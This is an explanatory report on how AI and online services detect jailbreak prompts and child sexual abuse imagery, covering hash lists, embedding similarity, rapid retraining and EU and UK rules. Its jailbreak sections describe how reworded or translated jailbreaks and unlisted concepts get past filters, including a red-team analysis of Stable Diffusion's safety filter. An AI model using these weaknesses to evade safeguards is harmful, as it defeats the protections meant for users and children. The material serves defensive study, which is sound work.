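Operators can find false alarms by reviewing a sample of what the filter flagged, and users report many of them. Misses are much harder to find. In the earlier invented example, the classifier missed 10 abusive uploads among 10 million a day, so a reviewer would have to look at about a million unflagged uploads to find one. Operators instead rely on test sets, user reports and outsiders who look for weaknesses.

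Unlike a fingerprint match, a classifier's flag has no matching entry to explain it. Engineers can calculate which features of the input contributed most to a score, but the answer may be misleading. When Fomin gave less weight to features that depended on particular datasets, the 20 most important features changed for 98.1% of 1,000 sampled prompts. Without that adjustment, the explanation would often have included a quirk of the training data. Nobody has tested whether people find the adjusted explanations more useful.

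Telling users that a filter has fired can also lead to more false positives. In June 2026, Anthropic gave up a hidden safeguard that affected machine-learning work, after AI researchers complained. The company said that invisible safeguards can be narrower and cause very few false positives, but that hiding them had been the wrong trade-off. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* explains that people can bypass a visible safeguard more easily, so the classifier has to flag more requests, including some from harmless users, to remain effective.

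That right matters because people can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Users get a notice when Fable 5 passes a blocked request to another model. OpenAI returns a specific error code to developers when it suspends their access to a model over suspicious cybersecurity activity. Mark got no such notice before Google reported him.

A reviewer can usually decide an appeal against a hash match by comparing two files, but an appeal against a classifier often depends on facts outside the file, such as a doctor's request or a client's permission to attack a network. AI companies have begun to check some of these facts in advance. OpenAI, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and Anthropic, through its Cyber Verification Program, both offer vetted security professionals fewer restrictions. These programs help people whose work regularly triggers the classifiers, but not someone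 with a single unusual request.

Vetting users can also fail. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, a developer's guide to OpenAI's coding tool, reports that one flag can affect later, unrelated sessions on the same account, and that users with flagged accounts have sometimes been unable to complete the verification that would help them. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* warns that the company's classifiers may still block security work that an approved user has permission to do.

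## Known jailbreak prompts: string lists, similarity search and fast retraining

Many attackers copy other people's jailbreaks. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat collected jailbreaks and ranked them by users' votes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, the reusable text meant to get past the model's training, and a payload, the forbidden request that each user adds. An operator with a collection of known exploits can search new prompts for the same text, compare new prompts with the exploits by meaning, or train a classifier on them.

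### String and pattern lists

Hashing the whole prompt is little use here, because the hash changes with each new request attached to the jailbreak. An index of short word sequences, like those used to find copied text, can detect the jailbreak text whatever request comes with it. Such an index seldom flags ordinary users, though it would flag a researcher who pasted in a known jailbreak to ask how it works.

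A reworded jailbreak can get past a filter that matches exact strings. Regular expressions, which are search patterns, can catch some rewordings by requiring certain phrases but allowing other words between them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write these patterns from observed jailbreaks. They kept a pattern only if it matched the jailbreak and none of a set of harmless prompts. Patterns written from one example of each of six jailbreak strategies, plus machine-written variants, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold. They were much less effective against attacks that used a new variant of the strategy.

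The number of possible jailbreaks is also a problem for any list. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

### Similarity search

Similarity search compares embeddings, so it can match a reworded or translated jailbreak that shares no phrases with the listed one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

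cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter computes the embedding *f*(*x*) of a new prompt *x*, finds the most similar entry *c* in the list *C*, and flags the prompt if the similarity reaches a threshold *τ*:

*s*(*x*) = max cos(*f*(*x*), *c*) over all *c* in *C*, flagged if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*

The invented embeddings below have three numbers each, while real ones often have about a thousand. The list has a single entry, (2, 2, 1). The first prompt's cosine with that entry is (6×2 + 3×2 + 2×1) / (7 × 3) = 20/21, or about 0.95.

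| New prompt | Embedding | Similarity to the listed jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly reworded copy | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 |
| Student's question about how such prompts work | (4, 4, 7) | 0.85 |
| Same trick, completely rewritten | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 |
| Question about baking bread | (1, −2, 2) | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter catches the light rewording, misses the complete rewrite and wrongly flags the student's question. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets the question through, and lowering it to 0.7 catches the rewrite, but no threshold does both. The question's embedding is close to the jailbreak's because general-purpose embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic. Whether the writer wants to study a jailbreak or use one may change the embedding very little.

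*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with a list of 13,811 known English jailbreaks. The table shows the recall with the threshold set for a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Test prompts | Recall, English | Recall, translated into Russian, Chinese or Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as the list | 25.6% | 20–23% |
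| Prompt injections, mostly built on templates | 91.9% | 79–88% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14–21% |
| Aegis 2.0, many kinds of unsafe content | 3.3% | 5–6% |

The second row is impressive, because an English string list would have missed all the translations. The last two rows are partly an unfair test of a jailbreak list, since many of those harmful prompts don't follow a known jailbreak template. The first row is the most worrying. The filter missed three quarters of the attacks in the collection that supplied its list, presumably because the harmless prompts there closely resemble the attacks.

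Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on the first set of prompts by 96.2% on average. The filter can't have been at the 1% setting in that test. Their counts imply that it missed only 4 to 14 of 500 translated harmful prompts, a recall of more than 97%, and in English a recall of 98% came with false alarms on 80% of harmless prompts.

At a fixed threshold, adding entries to the list can catch more attacks but can also flag more harmless prompts, because *s*(*x*) is a maximum and a new entry can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. At a loose threshold, a quarter of the list caught 94.8% of the English attacks and wrongly flagged 63.2% of the harmless prompts. The full list caught 98.1% of the attacks and flagged 80.1% of the harmless prompts.

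### Similarity search compared with a trained classifier

One remedy is to list harmless prompts too, and check whether a new prompt is closer to those or to the listed jailbreaks. In the small example, adding a harmless question at (1, 2, 2) would clear the student's prompt, which has a similarity of 0.96 to it. The filter would still catch the lightly reworded jailbreak, which is closer to the listed jailbreak, but it would still miss the complete rewrite.

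Qiu and Li (2026) compared this approach with a trained classifier in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. They first fine-tuned the embedding network on labelled prompts to move harmful prompts closer together and further from harmless ones. One detector then grouped the harmful and harmless prompts into 4 to 12 clusters each and classified a new prompt by the nearest cluster centre, or prototype. The other detector was a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings.

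| | Nearest prototype | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, WildGuardMix | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, WildJailbreak | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy, BeaverTails (questions with answers) | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Harmful prompts missed, TomGibbs (disguised requests) | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| New datasets: harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 32.6% | 47.3% |
| New datasets: harmful prompts missed | 26.1% | 16.7% |

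The classifier was slightly more accurate on familiar data and clearly better on TomGibbs. The last two rows are averages over 12 tests in which Qiu and Li built both detectors on one dataset and applied them to another. In these tests, the prototypes' accuracy was 1.59 percentage points higher on average, which Qiu and Li take as a sign of greater robustness. But the detectors mostly differed in their balance of errors, with the prototypes producing fewer false alarms and more misses. The prototypes' AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was only 0.0055 higher.

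The fine-tuning made much more difference than the choice of detector, raising the prototype method's accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points. A similarity search that performs this well is therefore a trained system, and a new kind of jailbreak may require more training as well as a new entry.

### Stable Diffusion's list of concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that was part lookup and part classifier, with a list of concepts instead of known bad pictures. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the published code how it operated. The filter uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to convert each generated picture into an embedding. It compares this with stored CLIP embeddings of 17 words or phrases, each with its own threshold, and blacks out the picture if any similarity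 is above its threshold. If the picture is close to any of three further "special care" concepts, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17.

The filter has a fixed list, like a lookup, and the matching entry shows why it blocked a picture. But it can also flag a picture that nobody has seen before, because CLIP has learned what each concept looks like. An operator could in principle add a concept by embedding a few words and choosing a threshold, without collecting examples or training anything.

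The filter also had weaknesses of both kinds. Its developers published the concepts only as embeddings, to spare users from reading explicit terms, but Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content, so the filter let violence and gore through, including violent pictures of children. The three special concepts described children, but they only made the filter stricter about sexual content. Developers who built on Stable Diffusion couldn't easily have found this gap, because the list was unreadable.

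The filter also missed some sexual pictures, because a single embedding represents the whole picture and the explicit part may have little influence on it. CLIP's associations caused false alarms too. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

### Rapid Response

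Peng and colleagues proposed that, since no defence had stopped every jailbreak, developers should also prepare to block new ones soon after they appear. Their benchmark simulates this by giving a defence a few successful examples of each of six strategies to adapt to. It then tests the defence on new attacks that use the same strategies and on attacks that use unseen variants of them. The variants simulate attackers modifying a jailbreak after it stops working.

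In the main technique, which Peng and colleagues call proliferation, a language model summarises the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and writes up to 1,000 similar prompts with other harmful requests. The best of their five defences fine-tuned a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. With one observed example per strategy, this cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for familiar strategies and 93.6% for unseen variants, averaged over three models of the time, including GPT-4o.

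Most of the benefit came from the generated prompts. Without them, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and unseen variants. With 1,000 generated prompts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Attack success rates only roughly halved for regular expressions and a simple classifier trained on embeddings, and both lost more of their effectiveness on unseen variants than the fine-tuned guard did.

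Another of the five defences finds the five listed jailbreaks most similar to a new prompt and gives them as examples to the guard model, which then classifies the prompt without being retrained. This worked better on unseen variants than the regular expressions did. Later systems develop the same idea. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) reduces each prompt to its underlying strategy before searching, and classifies the prompt directly if nothing on the list is similar enough. *LiSA* (2026) leaves the guard model unchanged and periodically updates a memory built from mistakes that users have reported.

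All five defences in *Rapid Response* increased refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, the collection of chatbot logs. Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase, which may be partly because the researchers also used WildChat prompts to train it and set its threshold. A service whose users write differently might see more refusals.

The 93.6% figure also covers only variants of strategies that the defence had already encountered. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a stricter test that holds out a whole type of jailbreak, much as Fomin held out whole datasets.

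### Retraining as jailbreaks change

*JailbreaksOverTime* measures how quickly a detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues found that weekly retraining prevented most of this decline without human labels. The detector classified each week's prompts and then trained on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, and having people label every prompt worked no better. The method depends on jailbreaks changing gradually. If a new jailbreak resembles older ones, the detector will probably label it correctly and learn its new features, but it may label a completely new kind harmless and then train on that mistake.

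For such cases, they built a monitor that separates the suspected exploit from its payload and tests whether the exploit makes a model answer other harmful questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds of jailbreak that the detector missed. The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. Jailbreaks might change faster if attackers were trying to get past it.

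Similarity search can also be used in reverse, to find prompts that are unlike anything in the training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measured how far each prompt's embedding was from those of familiar safe and unsafe prompts. The system used prompts that were too far from both for further training. AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two training updates, compared with four for Llama Guard.

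AdaptiveGuard fails when a harmful prompt looks ordinary. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested it on six threats that had got past a commercial guard model. It detected nothing unusual in two of them, both new kinds of misinformation, and never adapted to them.

*DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a guard on jailbreaks from an automated attacker that also evolves, without waiting for real attacks. It reports an average recall of 95.0% on nine benchmarks. Recall doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the guard would block.

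### How quickly companies patch

Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates the guard model it sells. Its staff used to collect examples, label them and retrain the model by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Since April 2026, an automated system has done most of this in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work.

Analysts first confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. The system keeps all the prompts that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and a sample of the rest. It then trains a new guard on these prompts and the data from earlier threats, so that the new guard still detects those threats. The system releases the new version only if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 95 out of 100 on the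 new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any older one.

In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, whereas the staff had previously handled three or four a month. The system failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data and passed it to the staff. Retraining also reduced false alarms. The original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The retrained version caught 97.7% and wrongly flagged 1.7%, because its training data included harmless prompts written in the same form as the harmful ones.

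The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before analysts notice and confirm a threat. Sangfor's guard also has only 1.7 billion parameters, so these times may not apply to the largest AI companies. Anthropic took two weeks to block the Fable 5 jailbreak, which was too slow for the US government. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

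A patch may also cover only the attacks that somebody reported. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but Penligent points out that this doesn't show OpenAI eliminated universal jailbreaks as a class.

Even fast retraining can start only after someone has discovered the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes many successful attempts than to cases where one answer could cause serious harm. The commentary *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers may keep new jailbreaks unused until more capable models are released, which would leave developers with no examples to train on until then.

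## Abuse imagery in AI services: known files, new files and generated images

Like a list of jailbreaks, a list of abuse images can only include items that somebody has already found, so AI companies also run classifiers. These are unusually hard to build and test because possessing the images they have to recognise is a crime in most of the world.

### How an image gets onto a list

Child-protection organisations compile most of the lists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches the internet for abuse images and takes reports from the public, the police and companies. The IWF's *All-time hash data* explains that assessors look at every image its analysts find and grade how severe the abuse is. A separate team reviews their decisions, and the hashes of the assessed images make up the IWF's list.

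Checking images is slow work, and having several people check each one reduces mistakes but exposes more people to abuse imagery. A match is useful evidence because a person has already judged the original image. It can still be wrong if the hash function confuses two pictures, as PhotoDNA occasionally does with portraits.

According to OpenAI's guide for developers, NCMEC offers separate lists of known CSAM, exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC and the IWF also share hashes under an agreement described in IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. Thorn, an American non-profit that develops detection software, has its own vetted library.

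Thorn's *2025 Impact* gives a rough idea of how rare this material is among ordinary files. Thorn's customers processed 415.3 billion files in 2025 and found 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, or about one in 78,000. The true share could be lower, because some of those files were presumably not CSAM, or higher, because the tools miss some. But the reported share is close to the one in 100,000 assumed in the invented example at the start.

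### Training on images that almost nobody may hold

Engineers can't collect abuse images to build a detector, as they can with spam messages, because doing so would be a serious crime. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) points out that American law also prevents companies from testing their models with child sexual abuse material, even if it is simulated. A company therefore can't test its own image generator the way red-teamers test a chatbot's safeguards against weapons questions.

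One solution is to work through an organisation that may lawfully hold the images. OpenAI did this for an image classifier it released on 16 November 2026. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test it on access-controlled data from past cases, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). Other developers have used the Child Abuse Image Database, a British government collection.

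Many past cases began because a company's tools or a user noticed something, so data from those cases probably contains few images of the kinds that usually escape notice. A classifier tested on this data may appear to have higher recall than it has in use.

Outsiders have rarely been able to check the accuracy of CSAM classifiers, because companies have relied on a handful whose developers published little about how well they work. OpenAI (2026) released its classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST has an interest in the classifier because its free safety software includes it, but ROOST also reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children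 and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

The model card also shows a large racial gap. The classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children and 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other groups, so it missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues say OpenAI should investigate the cause, and that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better because their developers publish no such figures. The problem is probably not unique to OpenAI. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* cites University of Bristol research which found that existing CSAM detection tools often do worse on victims from under-represented backgrounds.

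Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives several results from closer to real use.

| Tester | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on users' uploads | An estimated 48% fewer flags than its existing tool, for about the same number of abusive images | The existing tool's own error rates |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as novel CSAM | Flags with lower confidence |
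| invideo AI | One flagged case in four led to a ban | Whether the other three were mistakes |
| SafetyKit | Detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children | Photographs, and false alarms |

The first result means that reviewers would look at about half as many pictures to find the same amount of abuse. The second corresponds to a precision of at least 72%. It could be higher because some of the remaining flags may have been known CSAM. That is far better than the 0.9% in the invented example, partly because fal's reviewers checked only the classifier's highest-confidence flags. Another service could get a much lower precision if abuse images are rarer among its uploads.

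OpenAI provides the classifier for free to organisations that apply and are approved. These organisations need a process for reviewing flagged images and reporting them to NCMEC, which many small developers have never had.

### What the companies run on uploads

In September 2025, OpenAI said it compared uploads with hashes from Thorn's library and from its own child safety team, and ran Thorn's classifier to find new material. OpenAI's staff review content only after a classifier has flagged it. The company also uses block lists from the IWF, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Some users had uploaded abuse images and asked ChatGPT to describe them in detail, or used them in sexual role-play. A filter that screened only the text of these conversations could miss the most important evidence, the uploaded images.

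OpenAI's stated policy is to report and ban anyone who uploads CSAM or tries to generate it. In November 2026 it added a milder response for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. They get a warning, are directed to specialist help, and lose access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts may lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities.

Runway's staff review every flag from its hash check and its classifier, and report only what they confirm. They made 516 reports in 2025. Anthropic uses both methods on its "first-party services", meaning products it runs itself, so a company that builds Claude into its own product may need its own checks.

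### What Anthropic's numbers can and can't tell

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them (84%), and the classifier for novel material produced 2,018 (13%). Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

The split between hash matches and classifier detections depends on what people happened to upload, and perhaps on the order of the checks, so it doesn't show that hash matching works six times as well as the classifier. If a hash match settles a case first, the image isn't counted as a classifier detection, even if the classifier would have caught it too.

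Anthropic uses "novel" for anything that the classifier identified and the hash comparison did not, including "previously unconfirmed or unhashed material". An image that has circulated for years but isn't on Anthropic's lists would count as novel, so the 2,018 images the classifier found were not necessarily newly made.

The figures aren't enough to calculate the classifier's recall because they don't include how many unlisted abuse images users uploaded. Assuming each of the 2,018 reports correctly identified one image, the classifier would have caught 81% of these images if users had uploaded 2,500 of them, but 10% if they had uploaded 20,000.

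The figures don't give precision either, because they leave out how many flags Anthropic's staff rejected before reporting and how many reports NCMEC found to be mistaken. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's hash matching is as loose as Amazon's was, but a count of reports would not reveal it if it were. The figures also exclude any abuse images that got past both tools.

For the same reasons, Anthropic's 15,079 reports and Runway's 516 can't show which company detects abuse imagery better. ROOST warns that hotlines' totals reflect how much companies detect and report, and may rise simply because more companies have the tools. Many reports are also of little use. NCMEC told a US senator that millions of them lack basic information, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants*.

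### Generated images

A newly generated abuse image matches nothing on any list until somebody has found it, confirmed what it shows and added its fingerprint.

NCMEC's list of AI-generated CSAM covers images that have been through this process. A service that uses the list can block these images when people share them again, and can tell investigators at once that a matched file was made with AI. A company checking its own generator's output needs a classifier, because each run creates a different picture, which the list is unlikely to contain. It can still check uploads against hash lists, which may catch a known abuse photograph that somebody wants the generator to alter.

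The IWF found more generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Google says NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports involving AI-generated content in 2025.

Many AI-generated abuse images have real victims. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes people using AI tools to make new images of children whose abuse is already on record, and of children they know. NCMEC's *Generative AI* reports cases in which a child refused to send an offender a nude picture and the offender generated one to blackmail the child.

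Investigators nevertheless want to know whether an image is a photograph, because a photograph may show a child who needs help now. Google says that checking this by hand can slow the response to such children, and it has begun using classifiers to tag AI-generated CSAM automatically. OpenAI's new classifier provides a similar signal. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) objects to an American bill that would make platforms label each reported image as AI-made or not. It argues that mistakes are inevitable, that making the judgement is hard on reviewers, and that the available tools may be less reliable than the bill assumes. The most serious mistake is to label a real photograph as generated, since police might then give the case a lower priority.

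### Abuse images in training data

Two searches of training data show how much depends on what happens after a match. The first was of LAION-5B, a dataset of captions and links to about five billion pictures. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found that some of the links led to CSAM. He used hash matching to find known images, a classifier to pick out likely new ones, and then a nearest-neighbour search to find images with embeddings similar to those already identified. Child-protection organisations helped to confirm the results, and more than a thousand of the images proved to be CSAM.

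The dataset's makers later released a cleaned version, but this did not change the copies or models that people had already downloaded. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that developers had already trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on data that included some illegal material, and that many older models trained on unfiltered data are still easy to obtain.

The second search was Amazon's scan of public web content, which led to more than a million reports in 2025, nearly all of them mistaken. For months, almost nobody outside Amazon understood what these reports were. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of that year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that all 380,000 came from matching training data against hashes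 of known CSAM. Amazon said none of them concerned AI-generated images.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames the reporting form for part of the confusion. The form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for old photographs in training data, newly generated images and written requests. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the system, but that reports can only be as good as the information companies choose to give. Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its hash value, so NCMEC could not check the matches itself.

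Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold. It told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on. It had also set up a separate channel so that they wouldn't dilute its other reports. Amazon's warning was about missing detail, which is different from saying that most of the reports were wrong. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

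Journalists and politicians first mistook the reports for evidence of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn's letter then described them as matches to images of real victims, but very few of them turned out to be matches.

### British rules

American law requires companies to report CSAM they know about, but does not require them to look for it. Britain increasingly expects companies to search. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. It also extends an existing recommendation on hash matching to more services, and clarifies that this recommendation covers pornography sites where users share content. It further recommends that services ban users who generate, share or upload material that sexually exploits children.

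These measures still have to go through Parliament. They will then form part of Ofcom's codes of practice, which a company may depart from if it meets its legal duties in another way. Ofcom can't use the codes to recommend this kind of scanning for private messages. For those, it would have to use its separate power to issue a Technology Notice, which can require a particular company to use accredited technology. In a report on that power, Ofcom (2025) said it planned to advise the government on minimum standards of accuracy. Such standards would be valuable for classifiers because few developers publish their error rates.

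### The European rules, lapsed and renewed

European Union law protects the confidentiality of messages sent through services such as webmail and chat apps. From 2021, a temporary exception let providers scan those messages for child abuse. It was due to expire on 3 April 2026, while governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating a permanent law.

The Parliament agreed to extend the exception but wanted to narrow it. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, members voted 458 to 103 in March 2026 to allow scanning only for material already identified as CSAM or flagged as possible CSAM by a user, a trusted flagger or an organisation. They also wanted scanning to target users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection to such material. Under these terms, a provider could not have run a classifier over everyone's messages.

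The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, wanted to extend the existing rules unchanged. Talks deadlocked on 16 March because the European Parliament insisted on a narrower scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Later that month the Parliament rejected the proposed extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed.

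The Council and the Parliament revived it in July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. The final text, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not limit providers to known material. Classifiers are therefore allowed, under several conditions:

- A person must confirm material that nobody has previously identified as CSAM before the provider reports it.
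- The provider must assess the effect of each technology on data protection and consult the supervisory authority before using it. Technology that is new to these services brings further reporting duties.
- The technology must keep errors to a minimum, and a tool that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not work out what a message is about.
- Providers must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology.

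The Parliament did win one large exclusion, for end-to-end encrypted messages, so the rules provide no basis for scanning them by either method.

Under the requirement for human confirmation, hash matches count as safer evidence than classifier results. That is reasonable for exact or strict matching, but Amazon's loose matches were less reliable than many classifiers. A provider that set its threshold as Amazon did would still have to meet the law's general accuracy requirement, but it could report a match without anyone reviewing it first.

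These rules cover services that people use to write to one another, so they probably don't cover conversations with a chatbot. If they don't, the EU's general data protection law governs what a company may scan in those conversations. Separately, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate CSAM or manipulate images to create it since 2 December 2026, as INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains.

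### The privacy case for matching known files only

With a hash check, a company learns only whether a private picture matches one on a list, and for nearly all users it doesn't. A classifier has to analyse what each picture shows, including whether the people in it are naked and how old they look, for millions of users whom nobody suspects.

The EU concedes in its own text that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and that permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of everyone's messages interferes with their right to confidentiality. Birgit Sippel, who led the Parliament's work on the extension, argued that it had to be limited to hashed and flagged material to be proportionate and to survive in court.

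Error rates make this argument stronger. On a service the size of WhatsApp in 2017, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of images would flag about 4.5 million harmless pictures every day, and one with a hundredth of that error rate would still flag 45,000. A classifier for child abuse is most likely to wrongly flag children in the bath, young-looking adults in private photographs, and medical pictures like the one that led Google to close a San Francisco father's account.

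Human review can keep a mistaken flag from becoming a police report, but it requires a stranger to look at some of the most intimate pictures people own. The main safeguard against wrongful accusation therefore invades people's privacy. Some of these pictures would show teenagers who had sent them to a boyfriend or girlfriend. The classifier might identify such a picture correctly, but the review could still humiliate the child it was meant to protect.

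The Bristol researchers warned that people could repurpose data collected for child protection to analyse private communications or limit free speech. A government could abuse a hash list too, but it would have to list particular files, whereas a classifier can learn to recognise a whole subject, such as protest banners, even in new pictures.

### The child-protection case for classifiers

Matching files against a list of known abuse images helps children whose abuse has already come to light, by stopping the pictures from spreading further. It can't detect new pictures that aren't yet on the list, which are the ones most likely to lead police to a child who is still in danger.

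The Parliament's exception for flagged material would do little to fill this gap. Two offenders exchanging pictures will not flag each other, and a child under threat may be too frightened to flag anything. Limiting scans to existing suspects would miss offenders who are not yet suspected, and a classifier's flag is sometimes the first sign of such an offender.

Reports of newly created CSAM have increased more than 200-fold in three years, and reports of grooming twelvefold, according to European Commission figures in CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The Commission names misuse of AI as one cause. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, but offenders who can generate new images on demand have little need to reuse a listed file, so a rule limited to known files would cover a shrinking share of the abuse.

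Every entry on a hash list was once an unknown image that somebody had to find. Classifiers help reviewers find new images and decide which cases are most urgent. If services stopped using classifiers, hash matching would slowly become less useful too.

Supporters also disagree with academics who likened scanning on users' devices to installing video cameras in people's homes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* says such a system would check only pictures and videos being sent from the device, not everything people did in private. The two kinds of error are also very unequal, because a company can apologise for a wrong flag and restore the account, whereas a missed image may leave a child with an abuser for years.

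The last point is persuasive when a person reviews the flag promptly and listens to the user, which did not happen in the case of the father in San Francisco. The privacy argument is strongest for messages between people. It is much weaker when a company checks the output of its own image generator, because a wrong flag there usually means the user loses one generated picture, as long as nobody reports it to the police without looking at the picture first.

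Much of the disagreement over private messages is about how many innocent people's pictures reviewers see for each child they help to find. Nobody has published that ratio. The renewed European rules should provide part of the answer, because providers must publish their false positives within six months of the rules taking effect, but providers don't have to estimate how much abuse they missed.

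## Combining lookup and classifiers in one system

Companies increasingly run classifiers alongside hash matching to find both known and novel abuse images, according to *Understanding CSAM detection*, an explainer from the industry group Tech Coalition. A service that uses both can check the hash list first and send only unmatched items to the classifier. It can also run both on everything and act if either one flags an item, or act only when both do.

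Checking the list first and running the classifier only on items that don't match flags the same items as running both on everything and flagging whatever either one catches. It saves little computing when forbidden items are rare. If a hypothetical service receives 10 million uploads a day and only 86 match the list, the classifier still has to run on all the others.

In that example, the lookup finds 76 of the 100 abusive uploads and wrongly matches 10 harmless ones. The classifier finds 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the day's uploads divide as follows.

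| Lookup | Classifier | Abusive uploads | Harmless uploads | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Flag | 68.4 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |
| Match | No flag | 7.6 | 10 | 43% |
| No match | Flag | 21.6 | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
| No match | No flag | 2.4 | about 9.99 million | almost 0% |

A service that acts on either result finds about 98 of the 100 abusive uploads. The lookup, with recall *r*₁, misses a share 1 − *r*₁ of them. If the classifier, with recall *r*₂, misses its usual share of those, the combined recall is

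R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) = 1 − 0.24 × 0.10 = 97.6%

The classifier therefore catches about 22 abusive uploads in addition to the lookup's 76, and raises about 10,000 false alarms. About one in 464 of the unmatched uploads it flags is abusive, compared with one in 112 when the classifier worked alone. The share is lower because the lookup has already removed three quarters of the abusive uploads and almost none of the harmless ones.

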